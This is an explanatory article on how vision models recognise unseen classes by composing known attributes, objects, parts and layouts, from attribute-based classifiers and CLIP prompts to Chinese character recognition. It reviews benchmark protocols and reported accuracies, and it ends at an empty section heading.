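# Recognising unseen classes by composition in vision models, and how reliable it is under distribution shift

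## What does it mean to recognise a class never seen in training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a list, such as cat, bicycle or lorry. Developers usually train one on labelled pictures, and the standard method needs pictures of every class on the list, which can be hard to collect. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (Pourpanah, Abdar and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet, a widely used collection, holds 14 million images in 21,814 classes, many of which have only a few images. *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition* (Guo, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives a conservative estimate of 3 million species for insects alone. For rare diseases or extinct animals, hardly any pictures may exist.

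People can often recognise a kind of thing they have never seen. A child who knows horses, and has heard that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes, can pick out a zebra at first sight. In recognition by composition, a vision model similarly names a class absent from its training images by combining attributes, parts or spatial arrangements that it learned from other classes.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) traces the idea to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who in 1988 treated systematicity, the ability to recombine learned parts, as a hallmark of intelligence. On that view, a system that can recognise a cat lying on a person should also recognise a person lying on a cat.

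### A class as a combination of values

To study recombination precisely, researchers describe a class by a few factors and the value that each factor takes. Colour is a factor, and "red" is one of its values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call such a setting a concept value. A class is then a tuple, an ordered list with one value per factor, such as (red, apple). With two factors of three values each, all possible classes fit in a small grid:

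| | apple | banana | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | seen | unseen | seen |
| yellow | seen | seen | unseen |
| green | unseen | seen | seen |

The training set has images for the six "seen" cells but none for the other three: red banana, yellow car and green apple. For example, it contains red things and bananas, but no red bananas. Compositional generalisation means predicting correctly on these unseen combinations. Combination coverage, the share of cells with training images, is six in nine.

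A tuple does not record how objects relate to one another, as Uselis and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper, so (person, cat) fits both of the pictures with the cat and the person. A value can also look different from one cell of the grid to another. Guo and colleagues point out that "old" shows as rust on a car and as wrinkled skin on a person. *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), a survey of work on attribute-object pairs, gives the similar example of wet cars and wet cats. A model that learned "old" only from cars has little basis for recognising it in a face, even though the value was formally in the training data.

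### Why most combinations stay unseen

If each of *k* factors can take *n* values, there are *n*^*k* combinations, so the count grows exponentially with the number of factors. Four factors with 20 values each give 160,000 combinations, five give 3.2 million, and seven give 1.28 billion. A collection of a few hundred million images could not cover the seven-factor case even with one image per combination. For attribute-object pairs alone, the count is the number of attributes times the number of objects.

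Covering every single value takes far fewer pictures than covering every combination. In the four-factor case, 20 pictures are enough if each one shows a new value of every factor, but they cover only 0.0125% of the combinations. The question of composition arises because a training set can easily contain every value but almost none of the combinations.

Real datasets also concentrate on common combinations. Uselis and colleagues (2025) tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images, and found that most possible pairs never appeared. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occurred rarely or never. Some missing pairs, such as "hairy tomato", have no practical use, so the raw count overstates the practical problem, though it is hard to say by how much.

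### What counts as a new combination

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a paper on language tasks, puts the usual conditions in a compact form that carries over to images:

$$\mathcal{C}_{train} \cap \mathcal{C}_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{train}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{train}$$

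*C* stands for the combinations, *P* for the single values (the paper's term is "primitives") and *R* for the rules by which values combine. Training and test share no combination, so the test is new. Each single value in the test also occurs in training, so the model had a chance to learn it. The values also combine by the same rules as in training, a condition that is doubtful for rusty cars and wrinkled faces. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) expresses the coverage of single values in terms of probability distributions and calls it compositional support, meaning that for each factor taken alone, the values that can occur in the test are exactly those that can occur in training.

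Without that coverage, the task becomes extrapolation, which means predicting on a value that never appeared in training. If the test contains a purple car and the training data contain nothing purple, no rearrangement of red, yellow and green yields purple. (For factors with a natural order, such as size, Wiedemer and colleagues use "extrapolation" only for values beyond the end of the training range, and "interpolation" when the gap lies in the middle.) In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) start from a definition that requires only that the training and test sets share no combinations. They find it too loose for comparing tests, so they add an index of how many values a test combination shares with its nearest training combination. Extrapolation is the zero point of that index, and none of the models they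 trained could properly generalise at zero on any of six datasets.

In a milder change, the same combinations appear in training and in use, and only their frequencies differ. For example, yellow cars may be rare in the training data but common on the road. All of these changes are types of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

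### Three cases

Researchers study recognition by composition in three situations, often in separate literatures.

One kind of unseen class is a new pair of a known attribute and a known object. For example, a model trained on green parrots, yellow sparrows and red cars has to label a yellow parrot. It must predict both "yellow" and "parrot", each of which appeared in its training images.

A class can also be unseen because the whole category is new and comes only with a description, like the zebra. If the factor is "animal", recognising a zebra is extrapolation, because no training image has the value "zebra". It becomes composition if the category is described by attributes or parts (shaped like a horse, striped, black and white) that other animals in the training set display. So whether a class counts as a new combination depends on the factors chosen to describe it, and a list that omits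 the stripes would leave zebras indistinguishable from horses. Guo and colleagues also note that the attribute list describes the category as a whole, whereas a label such as "yellow parrot" describes the individual picture. The list may therefore not fit a particular picture, for instance one in which grass hides the zebra's legs.

The remaining case is a known category in a domain where it never appeared in training. A domain is a group of images that share a style or source, such as photographs, sketches or the scans from one hospital. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, can recognise sketches of dogs. The training data includes both dogs and sketches, but no sketches of dogs.

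By contrast, when only the domain is new, the training data might contain no sketches of anything, for example, and the model has to recognise a dog in a style it has never seen. This is usually called domain generalisation, and Kempf and colleagues observe that it can amount to extrapolation.

### Zero-shot learning and the list of permitted answers

Zero-shot learning means recognising unseen classes from descriptions. The model receives images and a description for each seen class, but only a description for each unseen class. The description may be a vector of attributes that people write by hand, with one entry for "striped", one for "has hooves" and so on. It may also be a word vector, a list of numbers that a program derives from how a word occurs in a large body of text such as Wikipedia. Pourpanah and colleagues rate handmade attributes as accurate but laborious to produce, and word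 vectors as easy to produce but noisy.

Either way, the description gives the new class a position relative to the old ones. In a typical method, such as an attribute-based classifier, a model learns from the seen classes to map an image to a description vector, then picks the class whose description is nearest. This works only if the description captures what sets the class apart and relates to something visible. Some studies also include unlabelled images of the unseen classes in training. Pourpanah and colleagues object that this violates the premise that those classes are unseen, and it is worth checking whether a reported score comes from such a study.

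In the original form of the test, the model chooses among unseen classes only. That is unrealistic, since a deployed system meets familiar classes as well, and meets them more often. Generalised zero-shot learning makes seen and unseen classes compete for every image. Pourpanah and colleagues credit Chao and colleagues with showing, in 2016, that methods built for the easier test do badly on this one. The models lean so heavily towards the seen classes that they assign almost every image of an unseen class to a seen one. Researchers therefore often report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies,

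$$H = \frac{2 \cdot Acc_{seen} \cdot Acc_{unseen}}{Acc_{seen} + Acc_{unseen}}$$

which punishes imbalance. A model with 80% on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 50% but an *H* of 32%.

For attribute-object pairs, the list of permitted answers matters just as much. *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* gives the example of a model trained on images of hairy cats, red tomatoes and yellow mangoes, then tested on a picture of a yellow tomato. If the model may answer only with unseen pairs that occur in the test, the candidates are "red mango" and "yellow tomato", and a model that detects tomatoes but ignores colour gets this right. In the generalised closed-world setting, the three training pairs are also candidates, and the same model can't separate "yellow tomato" from "red tomato". The open-world setting allows every attribute with every object, which *FlowComposer*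 (2026) writes as $\mathcal{C}_{test} = \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O}$. This gives nine pairs, including "hairy tomato". The same picture therefore has two, five or nine candidate labels depending on the protocol, so accuracies from different protocols are not comparable.

### How CLIP turns a sentence into a classifier

Many current systems replace the handmade description with ordinary language. They rely on embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a model computes from an image or a text. A linear classifier keeps one weight vector *w* for each class, takes the dot product of each *w* with the image's embedding *z* to get a score, and chooses the class with the highest score. Training ordinarily sets each weight vector using images of that class, so a class without images has no usable weight vector.

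CLIP obtains the weight vector from words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two networks, an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*, whose outputs lie in the same space. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training increased the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each image and its own text, and decreased it for all mismatched pairs.

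To classify an image *x*, the user writes one prompt *p* per class, for example "A photo of a zebra." The text encoder turns each prompt into a weight vector, and the model computes

$$w_j = g(p_j), \qquad z = f(x), \qquad P(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\, w_j^{\top} z)}{\sum_m \exp(s\, w_m^{\top} z)}$$

All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of *w* and *z* is their cosine similarity. The factor *s*, the inverse of the temperature, is learned in training and capped at 100. It greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. In a hypothetical case where "zebra" scored 0.30 and "horse" 0.25, a factor of 100 would make the odds about 148 to 1 in favour of "zebra".

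Adding a class takes one sentence and no images, but the wording matters. "Crane" alone could mean the machine or the bird. Radford and colleagues found that putting the bare label in the template "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%.

A prompt can also name a single value. Uselis and colleagues (2026) give each value of each factor its own prompt and predict the factors one at a time, so four factors of 20 values need 80 prompts instead of 160,000. This helps only if the prompt for "red" works as well on red bananas as on red cars, which depends on how the image embeddings are arranged. One helpful arrangement is linear factorisation, where an image's embedding is the sum of one vector for each of its concept values, such as the vector for "red" plus the vector for "banana". The embedding of a red banana could then be calculated from three seen cells in the grid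 above, as red apple minus yellow apple plus yellow banana.

Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely for CLIP than the older literature does. They apply it to any dataset the model was not trained on, even if the model has seen the categories before. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. But they collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs using 500,000 search queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the training data very probably included captioned pictures of many ImageNet categories. CLIP could therefore score highly on zero-shot recognition of zebras after training on thousands of pictures of them.

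## How does a model build a new class from known attributes?

In 2009, Christoph Lampert, Hannes Nickisch and Stefan Harmeling introduced attribute-based classification, which turns a written list of attributes into a classifier. Someone fills in a table that states which attributes each seen and unseen class has. Developers then train one classifier per attribute on pictures of the seen classes, so that each picture of a horse is an example of "hooves" and each picture of a tiger is an example of "striped". For a new picture *x*, every classifier outputs the probability that its attribute is present. The model multiplies the probabilities that match a class's list and picks the class with the highest product:

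$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m = a_m^{c} \mid x)$$

*M* is the number of attributes, and $a_m^c$ is 1 if class *c* has attribute *m* and 0 if it does not. (This form assumes that every attribute is as likely to be present as absent beforehand.)

Suppose the classifiers give a picture 0.9 for "striped", 0.6 for "hooves" and 0.2 for "long neck", and there are three unseen classes to choose from:

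| | striped | hooves | long neck | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | yes | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 |
| skunk | yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 |
| giraffe | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 |

Zebra gets the highest score, even though the training pictures included no zebras. But if tall grass hid the animal's feet and the probability of "hooves" fell to 0.3, zebra would score 0.216 and skunk 0.504, so misjudging one attribute is enough to change the answer.

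Multiplying also treats each attribute as separate evidence, but real attributes overlap. For example, animals with hooves tend to graze. If the classifiers for "hooves" and "grazes" both respond to grass in the background, the product counts the grass twice.

*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on Animals with Attributes, which has 30,475 pictures of 50 animals, described by 85 attributes. After training on 40 of the animals, the model chose correctly among the other ten for 51.1% of pictures, compared with about 10% for guessing. On a set of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, it reached 38.8% among 50 unseen species. A newer method, which computes a weight vector for each unseen class from its whole description, reached 73.4% on the animals and 54.4% on the birds. All of these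 figures may be somewhat inflated, because the image features came from a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may have included some of the "unseen" animals.

### The pull towards seen classes

In those tests, the model chose only among unseen classes. When Chao and colleagues had it choose among all 50 animals, the accuracy of attribute-based classification on the unseen ones fell from 51.1% to 2.4%, while its accuracy on seen animals stayed near 78%. The newer method did better on the easier test, but its accuracy on unseen animals still fell from 73.4% to 0.4%. They attribute the drop to training the classifiers for seen classes only on pictures of seen classes. The "horse" classifier is never trained on zebras as negative examples, so it scores them too highly.

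Their correction, called calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \left( f_c(x) - \gamma \, \mathbb{1}[c \text{ is seen}] \right)$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class *c*, and the bracketed term is 1 for seen classes and 0 for unseen ones. Suppose a picture of a zebra scores 0.62 as a horse and 0.55 as a zebra. With γ at 0.1, the horse score drops to 0.52, so the model correctly labels the picture a zebra. But if a picture of a horse scores 0.66 as a horse and 0.60 as a zebra, its horse score drops to 0.56 and the model mislabels it a zebra. Raising γ therefore trades accuracy on seen classes for accuracy on unseen ones. Choosing γ well requires an estimate of how often unseen classes will appear in use.

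Chao and colleagues compare methods across the whole range of γ instead of choosing one value. A very large γ rules out all seen classes, and a very negative one rules out all unseen classes. Each value in between gives a pair of accuracies, one for seen classes and one for unseen classes, and plotting these pairs produces the seen-unseen curve. The area under the curve lies between 0 and 1. On Animals with Attributes, it was 0.366 for attribute-based classification and 0.583 for the best method. An alternative to adjusting γ, in which a novelty detector decides whether a picture shows an unseen class before any classifier runs, did worse with every method they tried.

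The researchers used the same measure to test how much of the difficulty comes from the class descriptions. They took 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes and described each by its word vector, which gave an area of only 0.04. They then kept the learning method but replaced each word vector with the average image features of 100 pictures of the class. The area rose to 0.25, compared with 0.35 for classifiers trained on labelled pictures of all 2,000 classes. Needing pictures of the unseen classes defeats the purpose of zero-shot learning, but the test showed that better descriptions alone closed about two-thirds of the gap.

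### From attribute lists to attribute-object pairs

An attribute list for dogs has no entry for whether one particular dog is wet. For that, researchers train models on pictures labelled with one attribute and one object, and test them on new pairs. They mostly use three datasets. MIT-States shows everyday things in different states, such as "mashed potato", UT-Zappos shows shoes by material and type, and C-GQA covers a wide range of real scenes. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, give their sizes:

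| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| attributes | 115 | 16 | 413 |
| objects | 245 | 12 | 674 |
| pairs with training images | 1,262 | 83 | 5,592 |
| unseen pairs in the test | 400 | 18 | 923 |
| closed-world list of answers | 1,662 | 101 | 6,515 |
| open-world list of answers | 28,175 | 192 | 278,362 |

The simplest approach trains one classifier for attributes and another for objects, then multiplies their outputs. If a picture gets 0.7 for "wet" and 0.9 for "dog", the pair scores 0.63, even if no training picture showed a wet dog. On the C-GQA dataset, 1,087 attribute and object scores cover all 278,362 pairs. *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes another early approach, which represents an object as a vector and an attribute as a matrix. Multiplying the "dog" vector by the "wet" matrix gives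 a vector for "wet dog".

CLIP can represent a whole pair without further training, using a prompt such as "a photo of a wet dog". But the general meanings CLIP has learned for these words may not match how a dataset uses them. *FlowComposer* describes CSP, a refinement that many later methods build on. CSP freezes both of CLIP's encoders and keeps the words "a photo of", but replaces the vectors for the attribute and the object with trainable ones. During training, the vector for "wet" might appear in prompts for wet cats and wet cars, and the vector for "dog" in prompts for old dogs and small dogs. At test time, the model combines the two vectors in a prompt for "wet dog".

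The other refinement, Troika, compares the image with three prompts, one for the pair, one for the attribute and one for the object. It combines the resulting probabilities as

$$p_{\text{pair}} + p_{\text{attribute}} \cdot p_{\text{object}}$$

so a pair can win because it matches as a whole, because its two parts match, or through a mixture of both.

Researchers score such methods with a version of Chao and colleagues' correction. As *DIFFCZSL* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it, they add an offset to the scores of all unseen pairs and vary it from minus infinity to plus infinity. They report the area under the resulting curve, the best harmonic mean, and the highest seen and unseen accuracy at any offset. Those two accuracies generally come from opposite ends of the curve, so a system with one fixed offset should not be expected to reach both. The highest unseen accuracy is in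 effect the model's accuracy when it chooses among unseen pairs only.

By this measure, trained prompt vectors help mostly with seen pairs. In the results Liu and colleagues collected for C-GQA, CSP improves on plain CLIP from 7.5% to 28.8% on seen pairs, but only from 25.0% to 26.8% on unseen pairs. On UT-Zappos the gains are large for both, from 15.8% to 64.2% on seen pairs and from 49.1% to 66.2% on unseen pairs, perhaps because CLIP's ordinary vocabulary fits the dataset's shoe labels badly. *FlowComposer* also reports that as Troika trains, its accuracy on seen pairs keeps rising while its accuracy on unseen pairs steadily drops.

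A model can score the attribute and object separately, score the pair as a whole, or do both. *CAMS* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares these options by removing components from a model that does both. On MIT-States, attribute and object scores alone gave a highest unseen accuracy of 40.9%. A single comparison between the whole image and the prompt for the pair gave 53.4%, and the full model gave 54.3%. On UT-Zappos, the separate scores did slightly better than the single comparison (72.4% against 70.2%), and the full model reached 76.6%.

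Learning only whole pairs can also make a model less accurate on unseen pairs. *FlowComposer* trains one network to shift an image's embedding towards the text embedding of its attribute and another to shift it towards that of its object, then combines the two shifts. In one test on UT-Zappos, a single network learned the shift for the whole pair instead. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 74.9% to 60.1%, while accuracy on seen pairs hardly changed. The single network probably fitted too closely to the pairs it was trained on.

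### An attribute looks different on different objects

The main objection to separate scores is that the same attribute can look different on different objects. *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, a 2017 paper by Ishan Misra, Abhinav Gupta and Martial Hebert, takes its title from one example. Wine and tomatoes are different reds, just as age looks different on a car and on a face. A classifier that learned "red" from tomatoes may therefore fail on wine, and no way of combining its output with an object score will fix that. This may be why scoring the parts separately did so badly on MIT-States, where attributes such as "old" depend heavily on the object. Leather varies much less between a boot and a sandal.

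Wu and colleagues reply by making the attribute score depend on the object. Probability theory allows this for any pair:

$$p(a, o \mid x) = p(o \mid x) \cdot p(a \mid o, x)$$

The second factor is the probability of the attribute given both the picture and the object. Multiplying separate scores replaces it with $p(a \mid x)$, which is correct only if knowing the object doesn't change the attribute's probability. For a picture of a puppy under an old oak, a separate attribute classifier might give 0.5 to "young" and 0.5 to "old", because both are present. If "dog" has a probability of 0.8, "young dog" and "old dog" both score 0.4. If the attribute score depends on the object, "young" might rise to 0.9 for the dog, so "young dog" would score 0.72 and "old dog" 0.08.

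The model first summarises the object, using embeddings of object names to give more weight to the relevant image patches. It then compares this summary with finer image features and extracts the attribute from the patches that match. The final score is the sum of the scores for the pair, the attribute and the object, not their product, because products of many small probabilities shrink towards zero. The formula is therefore more of a guide to the design than a description of how the model scores pairs. An object probability near zero would rule out a pair if the scores were multiplied, but the other terms can outweigh it when they are added.

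The measured benefit is modest. On C-GQA, removing both the help from object names and the dependence on the object lowered the highest unseen accuracy from 23.5% to 21.6%. When Wu and colleagues built their method on CLIP, it reached 39.6%, against 39.4% for the strongest earlier method in their comparison. Even with the formula, if "young dog" is an unseen pair, the model has no training pictures of young dogs and must still work out what "young" looks like on a dog from young trees or young cats.

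Liu and colleagues try to carry it over explicitly. For each seen pair, they average CLIP's embeddings of its training pictures and subtract the embedding of its prompt. The difference, which they call a residual, is the step from the words to the pictures. An unseen pair such as "sliced bread" has a prompt but no pictures, so its residual is missing. They estimate it from three seen pairs:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{sliced bread}} = r_{\text{sliced tomato}} - r_{\text{fresh tomato}} + r_{\text{fresh bread}}$$

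The subtraction is meant to isolate the change from fresh to sliced, and the last term applies that change to bread. Adding the result to the prompt's embedding estimates where pictures of sliced bread should lie. A small trained network then refines this estimate.

Each residual is a list of 768 numbers, but the arithmetic works the same way with one. Suppose "sliced" contributes 3, "fresh" 1, "tomato" 4 and "bread" 2. The seen residuals are then 7 for sliced tomato, 5 for fresh tomato and 3 for fresh bread. The rule estimates sliced bread as 7 − 5 + 3 = 5, which equals "sliced" plus "bread". Now suppose that slicing a tomato also exposes wet pulp, which adds 1. The residual for sliced tomato becomes 8 and the estimate for sliced bread becomes 6, which is 1 too high because it includes the tomato's pulp. The rule is exact if residuals are sums of one vector per value, as in linear factorisation.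 When they are not, the estimate is wrong because of the problem Misra and colleagues raised.

To reduce such errors, the method averages over every available route, including sliced pizza minus frozen pizza plus frozen bread, so pulp from one source has less influence. At least one complete route exists for 95.8% of the unseen pairs in MIT-States and for nearly all of them in the other two datasets. However, averaging cannot add features unique to sliced bread, because no seen pair contains them.

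Over the 400 unseen pairs of MIT-States, the average cosine similarity to the true centre of the test pictures was 0.29 for the prompt and 0.54 for the estimate refined by the add-subtract-add rule. The paper's other measurements weaken the case for the rule. A simpler estimate, which takes a weighted average of the residuals of the same object in other states (fresh bread, burnt bread, frozen bread), scored slightly higher, at 0.55. Removing the add-subtract-add estimate from the full model lowered the area under the curve from 24.3% to 24.2%, while removing the simpler one lowered it to 23.9%. With a single training seed, a difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be chance.

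A likely explanation is that much of the shift from CLIP's text embeddings to its image embeddings is the same for all pairs. The two kinds of embedding occupy somewhat different regions, so moving every estimate towards the images raises every similarity but does little to separate sliced bread from toasted bread. The evidence of a benefit is clearer on UT-Zappos, where the add-subtract-add estimate, used without the rest of the model, raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 24.2% to 28.6%.

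Tian and colleagues look for the missing context in image generators. A generator that draws a ripe banana from a caption must have learned how ripeness shows on a banana, whereas CLIP can match the caption by detecting "ripe" and "banana" separately. They align CLIP's embeddings with internal features of the image generator Stable Diffusion during training, then drop the generator. Adding this method to Troika raised the best harmonic mean on UT-Zappos from 54.6% to 57.6%. But the highest accuracy on seen pairs rose from 66.8% to 72.2%, while the highest accuracy on unseen pairs rose only from 73.4% to 74.0%, so most of the improvement seems to be in recognising familiar pairs.

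### What current methods score

For each dataset, the table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, on seen pairs, on unseen pairs with the closed-world list, and on unseen pairs with the open-world list. The figures for each trained method come from that method's own paper.

| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 30.2 / 46.0 / 14.3 | 15.8 / 49.1 / 20.6 | 7.5 / 25.0 / 4.6 |
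| Yang and colleagues (2025) | 53.0 / 54.3 / 22.3 | 71.6 / 76.6 / 66.4 | 46.7 / 42.1 / 11.7 |
| *FlowComposer* (2026), with Troika | 51.5 / 53.2 / 19.0 | 71.1 / 74.9 / 61.2 | 44.8 / 40.7 / 10.2 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 51.4 / 55.4 / 20.7 | 67.7 / 77.8 / 61.7 | 45.9 / 42.8 / 11.0 |

Liu and colleagues' method has the highest closed-world accuracy on unseen pairs in all three datasets. It scores 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than Yang and colleagues' method, which Liu and colleagues leave out of their comparison. Yang and colleagues' method is more accurate on seen pairs and in the open-world setting.

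Margins this small are weak evidence that one method is better, because results change by more when another group runs the same method. Tian and colleagues re-ran the method of Yang and colleagues and got 39.8% on unseen pairs of C-GQA, compared with 42.1% originally. When Liu and colleagues re-ran *FlowComposer* on UT-Zappos with the open-world list, they got 43.3%, compared with 61.2% in its own paper. The 18-point gap suggests that the two groups' set-ups differed, possibly in how they filter out implausible pairs. It is not settled which method is best in 2026.

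The choice of CLIP model matters more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on a smaller and a larger version of CLIP. On all three datasets, the older method Troika had a greater area under the curve with the larger version than their own method had with the smaller one. Scores from before CLIP also depend on the image network, and are now mainly of historical interest. The 2018 method that represents attributes as matrices uses a much weaker network, and reached 17.4% on unseen pairs of MIT-States and, in a later test, 3.9% on those of C-GQA, a dataset from 2021. Wu and colleagues had reached 34.8% and 23.5% without CLIP by 2025. Plain CLIP, with no training on either dataset, scores 46.0% and 25.0%, though its training captions may have included many of the "unseen" pairs.

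At one fixed offset the accuracies are lower than in the table. Liu and colleagues report both at the offset that gives the best harmonic mean:

| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen pairs, closed world | 38.2 | 58.2 | 37.5 |
| unseen pairs, closed world | 44.2 | 57.9 | 33.6 |
| seen pairs, open world | 29.3 | 55.7 | 29.4 |
| unseen pairs, open world | 16.6 | 46.0 | 9.4 |

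Even these figures are a little optimistic, because finding the best offset requires the test labels, which a deployed system would not have.

The open-world results are much worse on MIT-States and C-GQA, where the list of answers grows by factors of about 17 and 43. On UT-Zappos it doesn't even double. (The size of the open-world list can itself vary. Wu and colleagues count 453 attributes and 870 objects in C-GQA, which would make 394,110 pairs.)

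The closed-world list also makes the task easier than its length suggests. All three datasets average fewer than two unseen test pairs per object. When the model chooses only among unseen pairs, recognising the object therefore often leaves one or two possible attributes, as with the yellow tomato in the earlier example. Results from Liu and colleagues' separate classifiers support this reading. On pictures of unseen MIT-States pairs, the object classifier was right 47.6% of the time, and the attribute classifier, choosing among all 115 attributes, was right only 27.1% of the time. Yet the full model named 55.4% of the pairs correctly. Its whole-pair scores account for some of that accuracy, but the short list must also contribute.

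Some predictions counted as errors may be correct, because each picture has only one attribute-object label, although several may be true of it, and some labels are near-synonyms. Wu and colleagues trace some of their model's failures on MIT-States to pairs of labels such as "highway" and "road", or "thick" and "folded". Liu and colleagues say their method corrects mistakes such as "wet basement" for "damp basement" and "large tree" for "tall tree", but a damp basement is wet, and most tall trees are large. In such cases a higher score may only mean that the model has learned which word the annotators preferred.

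These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. It probably lowers open-world scores more than closed-world scores, because a list of 28,175 pairs contains far more near-synonyms than a list of 1,662. Part of the drop may therefore come from accurate descriptions that are counted as wrong because they don't match the label.

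## How does a model recognise a new class from its parts and their arrangement?

An attribute list records what an object has, but not where. Some classes differ only in the arrangement of their parts. The Chinese character 杏 ("apricot") has the component 木 ("tree") above the component 口 ("mouth"), while 呆 ("dull") has 口 above 木. Their component lists are identical, so a model that recognises them by composition also needs the layout.

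Chinese characters are a good test case for this kind of composition because a relatively small set of parts makes up far more characters than any collection of images covers. Chen, Li and Xue (2021), in *Zero-Shot Chinese Character Recognition with Stroke-Level Decomposition*, count 70,244 characters in a Chinese national standard, but only about 3,900 in HWDB, a collection of 2.7 million handwritten samples from 720 people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Radical Analysis Network for Zero-Shot Learning in Printed Chinese Character Recognition*, cite a standard that breaks 20,902 characters into 560 recurring parts, called radicals. Unlike most photographs of natural objects, the characters also have their parts listed in databases, so researchers can work out which parts appeared in a model's training data.

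### Writing down parts and layout

The usual notation for the structure of Chinese characters is the Ideographic Description Sequence, which puts a symbol for the layout before the parts. It has twelve layouts (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Chinese Character Representation with Formation Tree*). Two arrange three parts in a row or a column, and the other ten arrange two parts, for example side by side, one above the other, or one around the other. The symbol ⿱ means "first part above the second", so 杏 is ⿱木口 and 呆 is ⿱口木.

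A part can have a layout of its own. The character 想 ("to think") has 相 above 心 ("heart"), and 相 has 木 and 目 ("eye") side by side. The full description of 想 is ⿱⿰木目心, where ⿱ means top-bottom and ⿰ means left-right. This string represents a tree with the top-bottom layout at its root and an upper branch that splits into left and right. Zhang and colleagues write the same tree with letters and braces as d { a { 木 目 } 心 }, using "d" for top-bottom and "a" for left-right.

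A character is an unseen combination if it appears in no training image but all its radicals and layouts appear in training characters. Characters can have few or many parts, whereas attribute-object pairs always have two values.

### Predicting the parts and looking them up

One family of methods treats recognition as writing a caption. In Zhang and colleagues' radical analysis network, one network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a second outputs the description one symbol at a time. At each step, the second network computes a weight for every position in the grid, so the next symbol depends mostly on one region. It also keeps a running total of earlier weights, which helps it avoid repeating or skipping a radical. When it outputs the left-right symbol, most of the weight falls on the gap between the two radicals.

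Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the network using a set of 26,079 characters in a single font, made up of 361 radicals in 29 layouts. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole caption matched. After training on 2,000 characters, the network recognised 55.3% of 14,079 unseen characters, and after training on 10,000 it recognised 85.1%. They estimated that about 500 characters are enough to cover every radical and layout, but training was unreliable on such small sets. The network therefore needed training examples of the parts in many different characters, not just enough characters to cover every part.

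Captions are also fragile, because one wrong symbol spoils the whole answer. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RZCR*, illustrate this with a simple calculation. A character's description averages 7.76 symbols at the level of radicals and 12.88 at the level of strokes, the single pen movements that make up a radical. If a model gets each symbol right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect sequence is

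$$0.9^{7} \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

for seven radical-level symbols or twelve strokes. A dictionary can repair some of these errors. If the predicted sequence matches no character, the model takes the entry with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

Chen and colleagues combine this lookup with strokes. They sort all strokes into five types: horizontal (1), vertical (2), left-falling (3), right-falling (4) and turning (5). In the conventional stroke order, 杏 is 1234251 and 呆 is 2511234. Some characters share a sequence, such as 土 ("earth"), 士 ("scholar") and 工 ("work"), which are all 121. Among 3,755 common characters, about 92.5% of the sequences belong to only one character, but one sequence belongs to seven. When a sequence is shared, the model compares the image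 with printed pictures of the candidates and picks the most similar.

In *STAR*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the way predicted strokes are looked up in the dictionary makes a large difference to accuracy. In one of their examples, the network missed the last stroke of 团 ("group") and output 25123 instead of 251231. Five dictionary entries were one edit away from that output. Chen and colleagues' rule takes the first, which belongs to 闭 ("to close"). Zeng and colleagues instead compare the image with a printed picture of each of the five, which gave the right answer. In their re-run of Chen and colleagues' method on printed characters, this change alone raised accuracy from 69.0% to 76.7% after training on 2,755 characters. Training the model to predict radicals as well as strokes raised it to 80.0%.

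### Matching the image to a description

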